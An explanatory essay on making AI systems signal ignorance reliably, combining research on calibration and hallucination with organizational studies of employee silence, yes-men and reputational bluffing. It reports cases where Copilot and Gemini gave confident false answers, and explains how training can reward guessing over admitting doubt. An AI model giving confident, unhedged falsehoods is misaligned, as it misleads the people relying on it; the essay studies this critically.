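# Designing AI systems that reliably signal ignorance to the people relying on them

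## What a signal of ignorance is and what makes it reliable

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot produce fluent answers whether or not they have the facts. A signal of ignorance is anything in an answer from which the person relying on it, such as a user, manager or operator, can learn that the system does not know or is unsure. Machine-learning researchers study how to get models to give such signals. Organizational researchers have spent decades on the related question of why people so often fail to tell their bosses about their doubts.

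In October 2025 West Midlands Police wrote a risk report for Birmingham's safety advisory group, a panel that advises on public events, about an upcoming football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The report gave Maccabi's most recent UK match as one against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, which never took place. Cooke (2026), the head of the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reported in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that one interviewee told inspectors the line came from a search with Copilot. The chief constable had told MPs that the force did not use AI. He later conceded in a letter that Copilot was the source, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*.

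The advisory group had recommended the ban on Maccabi's fans on 16 October, eight days before the date of the report, so Copilot shouldn't be blamed for the ban. The nonexistent match was also one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed, and he attributed much of the trouble to confirmation bias in the force. Still, "I can't find an earlier match" would have been a good enough answer for the police, since anyone can check a fixture list in a minute. Instead, the false answer went into a commander's report, apparently with approval from the top of the force, and then to a panel that planned to use the report to reconsider the ban.

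### The forms of a signal, and four steps

A system can signal ignorance in several ways. A hedge is a phrase such as "I think" or "possibly". A stated probability puts a number on the doubt ("I'm 60% sure"). An abstention declines to answer, as in "I don't know". A request for help asks the person relying on the system for something it lacks, such as a clarification or a second opinion. These forms are not interchangeable, partly because doubt has different causes. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, contrast a reply saying that the answer depends on what the user meant with one saying that the model does not recall the fact. The user can resolve the first kind of doubt by rephrasing the question but needs a different source for the second.

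The forms also differ in how many correct answers they withhold. Suppose a system has 100 answers, each with a 60% chance of being right. If it abstains on all of them, the person relying on it loses about 60 correct answers along with about 40 errors. If it hedges, the person gets all 100 and knows to be careful. For this reason, Yona and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination", the usual term for a plausible falsehood from a language model, for errors given without a hedge.

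Whatever its form, a signal works only if four things happen:

1. The system registers that it does not know. Something in its internal computation differs between this answer and one that it has good grounds for.
2. The system puts the doubt into its answer.
3. The doubt reaches the relying person, who may be several hands away.
4. The relying person understands it, as roughly the right amount of doubt about the right point.

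If each of the four steps succeeds 90% of the time when the steps before it have succeeded, the whole chain succeeds about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). About a third of the system's ignorance therefore goes unnoticed, even though each step seems reliable on its own.

Registering is the hardest of these to observe. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes asking a widely used chatbot for the title of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong, and then three different birthdays, also all wrong. Someone who saw only one of those answers had no reason to doubt it, but seeing all three would have shown them that the chatbot was guessing. Yona and colleagues define a model's intrinsic uncertainty as its tendency to give conflicting answers when asked again. By that definition, the model was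 uncertain about Kalai, but its answers did not express that uncertainty. A model can also repeat the same error consistently, and in those cases it may have no uncertainty to report.

A report can omit uncertainty because the reporter registered it but withheld it, or because the reporter never registered it. Either could have happened in the Birmingham case. The failure could also have been in delivery, if Copilot's answer included a caveat that was lost somewhere between the search and the report. A member of the advisory group reading the finished document could not have told which of these failures had occurred.

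People also have to understand the signal. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran experiments in which 301 people read questions along with a model's explanations of its answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they took from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers and did not show to participants. People who read the models' default explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People's estimates were more accurate when the explanations opened with wording matched to the model's confidence.

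Some of that overestimation may come from the study's design. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the range of model confidence evenly, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and participants may have expected a more ordinary mix of questions. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are also old now. The effect of length is harder to explain in these ways, because it concerns how people read and has little to do with how good the model is.

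### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. A perfectly calibrated system is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every confidence level p.

Calibration alone does not make a signal useful. A system that is right 60% of the time and attaches "60% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Yona and colleagues use this example to distinguish calibration from discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A system that verbally hedges every answer has the same defect.

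The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (ties count half). A perfect signal scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. For realistic factual questions, Yona and colleagues found published scores mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its errors to 5% by abstention meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 and above. These losses are simulated, and some of the published scores come from models as old as GPT-4, so current systems may do better. Whatever the model's age, though, good calibration doesn't guarantee useful discrimination.

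### What a good signal saves

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. Each uncaught error counts as a loss of 10, and each check counts as a loss of 1. Checking an answer always finds the error if there is one.

| What the relying person checks | Checks | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| Everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 30 flagged answers, 18 of them wrong | 30 | 2 | 50 |
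| 30 answers flagged at random, 6 of them wrong | 30 | 14 | 170 |
| 5 flagged answers, all 5 wrong | 5 | 15 | 155 |

The good flags halve the cost of checking every answer. The random flags are just as frequent, but they leave the person relying on the assistant much worse off than checking every answer without flags. Flags that are never wrong but very rare are almost as bad as the random ones. A signal therefore has to separate right answers from wrong ones and appear often enough to cover most of the errors.

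The random flags do damage when people trust them. A check costs 1 and saves 10 times the chance of an error, so checking is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 10%. Under the good flags, only 2 of the 70 unflagged answers are wrong, about 3%, so it makes sense to leave those answers unchecked. Under the random flags, 14 of the 70 are wrong, which is 20%, the same as for the whole batch. A person who knew this would ignore the flags and check everything.

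If 30 flags catch *h* of the 20 errors, the cost is 30 + 10 × (20 − *h*), which is below 100 only when *h* is at least 14. The flags in the table that caught 18 errors have an AUROC of about 0.88, slightly above the published range. Flags that caught 15 would score about 0.78, in the middle of that range, and bring the cost to 80. Flags that caught 13 would score about 0.72 and save nothing. These figures are rough because a yes-or-no flag and a graded confidence score aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a signal of middling quality can save little when checks cost little.

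Stated probabilities have an advantage because the person relying on them can set the cut-off for checking. Someone with more to lose from an error can check every answer below 99%, while someone with less to lose can check only those below 80%. Calibration matters because if answers marked "95% sure" are right only 80% of the time, the person in the example will skip checks that would have been worth making.

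Outside the example, the harm from relying on a wrong answer can far outweigh the effort of checking it. At the end of August 2026, rescuers reached three novice hikers who had spent the night stranded in a canyon on Mount Shasta in California. The hikers said they had relied heavily on Gemini, which recommended far too little food and water, according to the sheriff's office in ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026). The sheriff's office recommends checking by phone with the ranger station. One such rescue isn't a trend, and a Forest Service manager on the mountain told Peterson (2026), in *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry*, that 2026 was shaping up as an average year for rescues there. But he also said of the hikers, "I think they kind of turned their brains off", which suggests that they didn't check the advice.

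The police inspectorate recommended the opposite policy. Its full report on the Birmingham affair calls for guidance that safety advisory groups should always have a person verify AI-generated material, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). Given the numbers above, that is the right choice for anyone without a signal they can trust, but it gives up much of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

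### Models and subordinates

A system may leave out a doubt that it has registered partly because of how developers train it. A language model is a program that computes, for any stretch of text, how likely each possible next word is. Developers first adjust it to predict the next word across huge amounts of writing. As OpenAI points out, nothing in that writing labels a statement true or false. The model can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none, so the model learns to produce dates that merely look right. Developers then use approval feedback, in which people compare answers and choose the ones they prefer. They train a second model (the reward model) to predict those choices, and adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such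 as a sum with a known result or code that must pass a test. A correct answer receives a reward, and if admitting ignorance is rewarded no more than an error, guessing gives the higher expected reward.

Organizational researchers use the terms voice and silence for what people do with such doubts at work. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) defines upward voice as voluntarily bringing suggestions, concerns, opinions or information about problems to someone higher in the organization, and silence as withholding them. *Towards an integration of employee voice and silence* (Nechanska, Hughes and Dundon, 2018) traces much of this research to a 1970 work by Hirschman, who saw voice as a way of changing an objectionable state of affairs. An employee who never noticed a problem isn't silent about it in this sense, and one who did notice may keep quiet because of the situation, for example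 because they feel they have little power.

That raises the central question of whether pressures in training act on models as incentives and norms act on subordinates. A subordinate reports to someone whose approval matters, and training moves a model towards answers that people approve of or that a grader marks correct. In both cases, admitting ignorance can lead to a worse result than guessing confidently. But an employee who keeps quiet is usually thinking about the consequences, whereas a model need not anticipate anything, because past scoring has already changed the numbers that produce its answers. A manager can tell an employee that the rules have changed, but experiments are needed to find out whether an instruction can do the same for a trained model.

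The comparison also assumes that the model has doubts to withhold. Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that models have well-calibrated uncertainty after next-word prediction and that later training degrades it. This evidence fits two explanations equally well: later training may teach models to leave their doubts out of their answers, or it may remove the doubts themselves. If it removes them, making it safe to admit ignorance would have no effect, because the model would have no doubts left to admit.

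## Why subordinates keep quiet about what they do not know

Fear of punishment is only one of several reasons employees keep things from their bosses. Most of the evidence concerns problems an employee knows about, such as a failing process or a colleague who isn't doing the work. Researchers have done much less work on employees who hide that they don't know something. The reasons for hiding a problem may not apply to hiding ignorance, so each needs to be checked separately.

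### Reluctance to carry bad news

People hesitate to deliver bad news even when they did not cause it. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect in 1970, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". An earlier experiment had suggested the same, but its participants were also concerned with the impression they made. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed their experiment to show that people held back specifically because the news was bad. Dibble (2008) calls the effect a robust finding in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*.

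The motive is less settled. A messenger may want to spare the recipient or avoid looking bad. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* reports an experiment with 309 people who had good or bad news for someone who contacted them face to face, by text message or by email. They were more reluctant to share bad news than good, and the channel made no difference. If they had mainly worried about how they came across, they might have been most reluctant face to face. Unlike earlier findings, the results were more consistent with a private fear of distressing the recipient.

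Fear of hurting the listener would rarely stop anyone from admitting ignorance. A manager who hears "I don't know if the part will hold" may be annoyed but is unlikely to be hurt. At work, though, people seem to hold back bad news more to protect themselves than to be kind, and self-protection is a reason to hide ignorance too. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reviews studies from the 1960s and 1970s in which subordinates toned down negative information they passed to their superiors. Those who did so most seemed to be the ones who wanted promotion and the ones who didn't trust their supervisor, although the findings were inconsistent.

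### Fear and futility

In a 2000 article, the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that silence can become the norm across a whole organization. Employees talk to each other, watch what happens to people who speak up, and come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous, pointless or both. Morrison and Milliken expected this to be worst in centralized organizations, and where managers differ demographically from their staff. The article proposed this theory but did not test it. *Sounds of Silence*, a version for general readers, cites a survey of 845 line managers as a sign of how common the problem might be. Only 29% of the first-level supervisors surveyed thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly.

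Milliken and colleagues then interviewed 40 full-time employees, all part-time MBA students at one large urban university, for 25 to 45 minutes each. Thirty-four (85%) recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with someone above them. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, and 23% said they were not comfortable at all. The researchers sorted the reasons for staying silent into eight groups, and most people gave more than one reason.

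| Reason for keeping quiet | Share of the 40 people |
|---|---|
| Own lack of experience or seniority | 32.5% |
| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| Hierarchy or an unsupportive culture | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Feeling that it would make no difference | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation or punishment | 22.5% |
| Worry about harming someone else | 20% |
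| Distant or unsupportive supervisor | 20% |

Fewer people mentioned punishment than mentioned being labelled negatively or damaging relationships. Milliken and colleagues speculate that someone labelled a "complainer" may lose people's trust, then their cooperation, then struggle to do the job well and eventually miss out on promotions. About three quarters of those who had kept quiet also said that colleagues knew about the same issue and weren't raising it either. A problem can therefore be widely known among the staff without the boss knowing about it.

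These are the recollections of a small and fairly young group, and nobody checked them against what happened. The researchers thought that people who wanted to look good would have under-reported their silence, because MBA students like to see themselves as able to speak up. The 85% is the share of people who could recall at least one such episode, and it does not measure how many of their concerns they usually hide.

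Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to speak up to an expected-utility calculation. In its simplest form, an employee speaks up when *q* × *B* is greater than *c*, where *q* is the chance that speaking up will change anything, *B* is the benefit if it does, and *c* is the expected harm to the speaker. Futility lowers *q* and fear raises *c*. If *q* is close to zero, even an employee with almost nothing to fear has little reason to speak up. The researchers add that fear also distorts the calculation, because frightened people more readily remember frightening examples and so overestimate the danger.

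Later research suggests that fear and futility have partly separate effects. Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* summarizes a 2021 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, which covered 162 papers. Although an employee either speaks or stays silent on any single issue, the amount people said and the amount they held back across many issues were largely independent. In a later review, Morrison reports that speaking up depended most on whether people thought they had an impact, while silence depended most on whether they felt safe. The evidence on silence is thinner, with about 12,500 respondents against more than 50,000 for speaking up. If the result holds, a manager can't assume that a subordinate who makes many suggestions is hiding nothing.

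### Rules that nobody states

An employee may also keep quiet without weighing the consequences. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. In the first of their four studies, they interviewed people at a large corporation and found that these beliefs led employees to withhold even suggestions meant to help the company.

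The reading notes *Implicit voice theories* (2012) list five of these beliefs: the boss identifies with the current way of doing things, and so will presumably take a suggestion as criticism; you need solid data or a solution before you speak; you shouldn't go over your boss's head; you shouldn't embarrass the boss; and speaking up hurts your career. Together, the beliefs significantly improved the researchers' ability to explain who stayed silent. This is a correlation, and some people may adopt a belief afterwards to justify having said nothing.

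The demand for solid data does the most to keep subordinates quiet about what they do not know. Under this rule, an engineer who suspects that a valve is faulty but hasn't tested it waits for the test, and the manager hears nothing in the meantime. The rule makes some sense, since no manager wants to hear every hunch. But if a whole team follows it, the manager hears about a problem only once someone is sure, and can't tell whether silence means that the team checked and found nothing wrong or that it has an untested suspicion. The rule filters out reports made with moderate confidence, where a hedge would be most useful.

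These beliefs also make subordinates a little more like language models, which can leave out a doubt without anticipating any consequences. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson, who write that reluctance is sometimes "not experienced as intense, discrete fear but rather as a sense of inappropriateness". Someone who keeps quiet because speaking feels out of place may be following a habit that made sense under an earlier boss, in which case a new boss's assurance that doubts are welcome may not change much, at least at first.

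### Low power and an open supervisor

About a third of the employees interviewed by Milliken and colleagues attributed their silence to their own inexperience or low standing. *An approach-inhibition model of employee silence* (Morrison, See and Pan, 2015) examined this in a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in many industries. *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*, by Morrison and See, reports that people in these studies who felt they had little power relative to others at work withheld more. The effect was significantly weaker when they regarded their supervisor as open to input.

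The surveys alone could leave the causation backwards, because people who never speak up may end up with little influence and feel powerless as a result. The experiment helps address this problem, and the surveys make it less likely that the experiment's result is a quirk of the laboratory. People's perceptions of their own power and their supervisor's openness were what mattered in the studies. A supervisor who would welcome doubts but doesn't seem to may therefore hear no more of them than one who wouldn't welcome them.

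Morrison's later review suggests that fear alone does not explain why people with little power keep quiet. It covers a study of 33 countries, which found that where people accept large differences in power, employees reported more silence out of resignation and more silence to protect others, but not more silence out of fear. The review also reports that supervisors gave higher-status employees more credit for speaking up, even when lower-status employees did it more often. Junior employees who think speaking up is futile may therefore be partly right.

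The review describes an inverted U, in which people speak up more as their relationship with the boss improves but can speak up less when it becomes very close. There are now so many conditions of this kind that Morrison finds it "unclear how to best advise organizational leaders".

### Team norms, and why counts mislead

Teams within the same company can differ greatly in what their members can safely admit. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defines psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking. Members of such a team are confident that their teammates won't embarrass, reject or punish them for speaking up. Psychological safety differs from closeness, since people in close-knit groups may be less willing to disagree.

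Edmondson surveyed teams at an office-furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees, and 427 people in 51 teams replied. They rated statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team", as well as how much their team engaged in what Edmondson calls learning behavior, which includes seeking feedback and discussing errors. Members of the same team tended to agree about its safety, so the ratings reflected differences between teams as well as between individuals. The correlation between safety and learning behavior was 0.80, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

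Some of that 0.80 probably comes from asking the same people both sets of questions, since someone who feels good about the team will rate everything highly. Edmondson therefore also asked managers outside each team who received its work to rate its learning behavior. With their ratings in place of the members' own, the correlation fell to 0.60, which is still strong, although the variance explained dropped from 64% to 36%. But the outsiders' ratings of learning and performance correlated at 0.81, so they may partly have been recording that a team was good. The survey also can't show whether safety came first, because teams may feel safe as a result of doing well.

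The idea grew out of a surprising result in an earlier study. Edmondson had expected hospital units with better leadership and working relationships to have fewer drug errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* describes the study, which covered eight units at two teaching hospitals. Over six months, medical investigators looked for errors through chart reviews, unit visits and confidential written reports. The error rates they found ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and were higher in units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly (a correlation of 0.74).

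Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report their errors. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error data nor the survey results, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. That ranking matched the order of the error rates, with one unit out of place. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), nurse managers in the stricter units tended to wear business suits, and one nurse there who had made a mistake said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." Managers in the more open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes.

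The best evidence for this explanation comes from splitting the errors by how the investigators found them. Errors found only through voluntary reports correlated at 0.79 with the quality of coaching. For errors that chart review also picked up, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. If the better-led units had been making more mistakes, chart review should have found more of them too. With only eight units, though, even a large gap between two correlations could be chance. The correlation for a direct measure of willingness to report was 0.55, which was also not significant. Edmondson acknowledged that the study couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected.

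Counts of reported errors can mislead. Suppose one unit makes 20 errors and reports 80% of them, while another makes 30 and reports 20%. The first unit has 16 errors on record and the second has 6, so a hospital that ranks its units by recorded errors will praise the wrong one. Acting on that ranking gives the first unit a reason to report less. Counts of admitted ignorance can mislead in the same way. A subordinate or an AI system that often says "I don't know" may know less than others or may just be more honest. Telling which requires a separate check on what they know, like the one chart review provided for the nurses.

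### Admitting ignorance

Milliken and colleagues asked people about problems or issues that concerned them at work, and 85% recalled keeping quiet. The most common type of issue, mentioned by 37.5%, was the competence or performance of a colleague or boss. Others included pay, harassment and disagreement with company policy. People's own ignorance was not among the eight main types, which is unsurprising given the question. We can therefore learn little from the 85% figure about how often employees hide the fact that they don't know something. Research on voice has other gaps of this kind, and Morrison noted in a later review that the standard questionnaires don't cover raising fraud, harassment or other misconduct.

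Someone who reports a problem risks looking disloyal or difficult, especially if the boss caused it, while someone who admits ignorance risks looking incompetent. Edmondson argues that people who ask for help or admit an error may damage their image, and may also lose promotions, raises and project assignments if the wrong person gets a bad impression. Citing a 1997 study by Fiona Lee, she says people are often unwilling to ask for help even when it would benefit their team or organization. She also draws on research about "face", which found that people value their public image and tacitly cooperate to protect their own and each other's. Expecting to be judged can be enough to keep people quiet, whether or not listeners really think less of an adviser who admits doubt.

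The risk probably isn't the same for everyone. Several of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed blamed their silence on being junior, and one explained, "I was new, learning my job". New employees have the most to learn, but they may be desperate to prove their competence. Or they may feel free to ask basic questions because they have little standing to lose and nobody expects them to know the answers yet. An expert may find the same questions much harder to ask because they are supposed to know the answers. The interviews can't settle this because they were about raising concerns, not admitting ignorance.

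Research on psychological safety comes closer, since Edmondson counted asking for help as a learning behavior. As an example of a team seeking feedback, she quotes a team leader who asked in a meeting, "Am I missing the mark with how to proceed?" But it would be partly circular to take the survey as proof that safety makes people ask for help, because its measure of safety already includes how easy it is to ask. The study notes *Psychological Safety* list the seven statements that measure safety, and one of them is "It is difficult to ask other members of this team for help", with agreement counting against the team. A better test would measure safety without that statement and then count how often people who lacked an answer asked for one.

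Subordinates sometimes seem to be hiding their ignorance when they are unaware of it. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, argues that important knowledge in software companies often fails to reach the people making decisions even though nobody is withholding it. One of his examples is a developer who knows that a system keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it, but who sees this as a technical trade-off and doesn't realize that it affects users' privacy. A manager who knows about the privacy concerns may not know about the 72 hours. Making it safer to speak would not help, because neither knows that there is anything to say. Even if the developer did raise the point, colleagues might discount it as outside a developer's expertise. Gogoll's argument is theoretical and concerns ethical questions in software, but the same thing could plausibly happen wherever different people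 know different parts of a problem.

An employee can hide a problem by saying nothing, but silence in response to a direct question would usually reveal ignorance, so the employee has to say something. This may be the most important difference between hiding a problem and hiding ignorance for the person relying on the answer. A confident guess is often the easiest response, and if it turns out to be right, nobody will ever know it was a guess.

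## How evaluation by a superior rewards agreement and bluffing

An employee may have good reason to bluff, or to agree with the boss, even if nobody punishes honesty. Economists have modeled workplaces in which employees want only a good evaluation. Employees in these models can still report dishonestly, because the boss has to judge them partly by their reports, and an honest report doesn't always make the best impression.

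### Agreement when nobody can check the answer

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argues that employees have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm relies on subjective evaluation. The incentive comes from the firm's need to motivate effort. In the basic model, as explained in Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a boss has a rough estimate of a number, such as the best value for a design parameter, and needs a better one. A worker can produce another estimate, which will be more accurate the harder they work. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only reward the worker for coming close to the boss's own estimate. People who rate a language model's answers without being able to check them are in much the same position as the boss.

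This works reasonably well while the worker has no idea what the boss thinks, since careful estimates of the same thing tend to be close together. Problems start when the worker gets a hint of the boss's opinion.

Suppose the number is the cost of a part, and the worker's estimate is 100. The boss has a private estimate that is equally accurate, and both estimates have an error variance (the average squared error) of 4. A rumor puts the boss's estimate at 140, but the rumor adds a variance of 8. Nobody has any other information about the cost (a flat prior). Only the ratios between the variances affect the result.

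As evidence about the cost, the rumor has a variance of 12, made up of the boss's error and its own. That is three times the variance of the worker's estimate, so it deserves a third of the weight:

best estimate of the cost = (3 × 100 + 1 × 140) / 4 = 110

As evidence about what the boss thinks, the rumor has a variance of only 8. The worker's own estimate also has a variance of 8 for this purpose, because both the worker and the boss may be off by some amount. The two therefore get equal weight:

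best match to the boss = (100 + 140) / 2 = 120

A worker who wants to be paid says 120, which is 10 more than he would say if he wanted to be right. The extra 10 is distortion rather than deference, because the accurate answer of 110 already includes the boss's judgment. In general, the distortion equals the distance between the rumor and the worker's own estimate (here 40) multiplied by the boss's error variance as a share of the sum of all three variances (here 4/16), so it grows as the boss's estimate gets worse.

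The boss loses information as a result. The boss's own estimate has a variance of 4, and an honest report of 100 from the worker would cut that to 2. A boss who knows exactly how the worker adjusts the report can correct for some of the adjustment, but the noise from the rumor remains, so the variance falls only to 3. A boss who doesn't know about the adjustment may mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

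Ignorance is also easy to hide in this example. A worker who has done nothing and repeats the rumor will miss the boss's estimate by an average squared distance of 8, the same as a worker who did the work and heard no rumor. The two therefore earn the same on average, while a worker who says "I don't know" earns nothing.

Prendergast concludes that firms may do better to give up incentive pay to keep workers honest, although they then lose the effort that the pay was meant to encourage. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that under optimally designed contracts, which they call integrity contracts, the worker both makes the effort and reports truthfully, so firms need not choose between the two. This is a serious objection to the claim that conformity is inevitable, but it has less force when, as is usual, a manager forms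 a general impression of who has good judgment and no contract specifies how to assess it.

Another objection is that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear, as Overcoming Bias points out, while the model implies that a sensible boss should keep quiet until the report is in. If the boss in the example announced the 140, the worker would report exactly 140 and the boss would learn nothing. Real bosses may speak up to show dominance, or because their own superiors are judging them by whether their staff agree with them. Either explanation would make the problem worse than the model implies, since the boss would no longer be trying to get an independent estimate.

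### Why checking the answer doesn't stop bluffing

If the boss could wait until the cost was known and pay for accuracy, the worker's best report would be 110, and the yes-man problem would disappear. But people may still bluff rather than admit ignorance, even when they know that every wrong answer will be discovered.

Suppose a boss puts a yes-or-no question to 200 advisers, and both answers are equally likely. Half the advisers are able and always know the answer. The others know it half the time and are aware when they don't. The boss can't tell the two groups apart but will eventually learn the right answer. Each adviser cares only about their reputation, meaning how likely the boss thinks it is that they are able.

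If everyone is honest, the boss hears the right answer from 100 able advisers and 50 less able ones, and "I don't know" from the other 50. Since able advisers always know, admitting ignorance shows that an adviser is less able and gives them a reputation of 0. A right answer earns a reputation of 100/150, or two thirds.

An adviser who doesn't know can guess instead. The guess is right half the time and earns the two thirds. A wrong guess earns 0, because able advisers never make mistakes.

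expected reputation from guessing = ½ × ⅔ + ½ × 0 = ⅓

Admitting ignorance earns 0, so all 50 guess. A right answer is now slightly weaker evidence of ability, because only 100 of the 175 advisers who give one are able. That lowers the value of a guess from 1/3 to 2/7, which is still more than 0. The boss now hears 175 right answers and 25 wrong ones, instead of 150 right answers and 50 admissions, and cannot tell which are wrong until it is too late.

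The boss catches every wrong guess, but this doesn't deter guessing, because a wrong guess hurts an adviser's reputation no more than admitting ignorance does. Admissions therefore need a separate reward, perhaps a bonus or credit towards promotion, which in this example must be worth at least a third of a full reputation. If it is worth more than two thirds, even advisers who know the answer do better by claiming ignorance. The boss could instead fine wrong answers, and a fine worth two thirds of a full reputation would cancel out the gain from guessing. Scoring rules that reward people for reporting their confidence honestly build on the same idea.

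The example assumes that able advisers know everything, so anyone who admits ignorance looks incompetent. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) allows for questions that nobody could answer, such as who will win a very close election. Competent experts in this model sometimes have no answer either, so admitting ignorance is weaker evidence of incompetence. Even so, checking whether answers were right never gets experts to admit ignorance if they care only about their reputation, or care only a little about the quality of the decision.

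That result depends on how the boss interprets a wrong guess. Backus and Little assume that a wrong guess can't count against an expert more than admitting ignorance would, because competent and incompetent experts without an answer are equally tempted to guess. Without this assumption, honesty is sometimes possible. The assumption seems fair for a boss who knows nothing about the subject, but perhaps not for one who has watched the same expert for years.

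Their solution is for the boss to check whether the question was answerable as well as whether the answer was right. In the model, competent experts can tell when a question is impossible and incompetent ones can't. A competent expert can therefore safely say "I don't know" to an impossible question. An incompetent one who says it may turn out to have missed an answerable question, while one who guesses may turn out to have confidently answered an impossible one. Everyone can be honest if

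*d* ≤ *c* / (*c* + *m*)

where *d* is the chance that the question is answerable, *c* is the chance that the expert is competent, and *m* is the chance of the likelier answer. If half of the experts are competent and both answers are equally likely, at most half of the questions can be answerable. Above that, incompetent experts will do better to guess at least some of the time, though competent ones can still admit ignorance. Backus and Little suggest having experts managed by other experts, who are better placed to judge whether a question had an answer.

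### Leaning towards the expected answer

Concern for reputation can also lead people to withhold evidence they have. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argue that managers sometimes copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. In their model, good managers tend to see the same evidence, so a manager who breaks with an earlier colleague looks less able. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, sums up the advantage of following others as "share the blame". Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that managers will usually herd in this model even if their evidence is independent.

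A single adviser can have the same incentive with no colleague to copy. Suppose everyone thinks the answer to a question is 80% likely to be yes, and an adviser has evidence, of a kind that is right 70% of the time, that it is no. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a yes falls to 63%:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

Yes is still the more likely answer, so an adviser who wants to look right says yes. The boss goes on believing that yes is 80% likely, when the evidence justifies only 63%. In this simple case, the adviser will report the evidence honestly only if neither answer starts out more than 70% likely.

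*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) extends this to evidence that comes in many degrees. It finds that complete honesty is impossible except in unusual cases, and that experts can credibly convey only part of what they know. In its main examples, experts lean towards what people already expect, because an extreme prediction looks like the product of bad information. But experts who know their own ability may exaggerate instead if the boss expects them to report their overall conclusion rather than the raw evidence. The theory therefore gives firmer grounds for expecting distortion than for expecting it in a particular direction.

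Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'*, argues that competition solves the problem of yes-men in business, because firms that rely on them lose money and tend to go bankrupt. Block therefore places the real problem in government. This is plausible where mistakes are costly and easy to trace, but customers may also pay for false confidence. Backus and Little quote the basketball executive Daryl Morey's story of a job interview at the consultancy McKinsey, where he was told that he wasn't certain enough in his opinions. When he replied that he wasn't certain, the interviewers said that clients were paying $500,000 a year for people who were sure.

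### Tests with real people

*Ingratiation and Favoritism* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2012) reports experiments with 500 students in Lyon. In each round, three "workers" answered trivia questions and a "manager" gave one of them 10 points and the other two 5. The workers saw the manager's opinion on a painting, a piece of music, a carbon tax or immigration, and in some versions they could change their own before the manager saw it. When their opinions differed from the manager's, workers moved closer in 56.6% of cases, but in only 31.6% when a random draw set the pay, which suggests that much of the conformity was strategic.

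The flattery was also effective. Most managers rewarded the best performance, but many also favored workers who agreed with them. Tying the managers' own pay to their workers' scores made them give performance more weight but didn't eliminate the bias. Charging workers a point to change their opinion reduced the flattery.

This isn't quite a test of Prendergast's model, in which agreement is evidence of good work. A worker's views on immigration aren't evidence of their trivia score, so the managers apparently just liked people who agreed with them. If so, measuring the work better can only partly solve the problem. When Robin and colleagues gave all three workers the same, longer quiz, managers put more weight on performance but still rewarded agreement.

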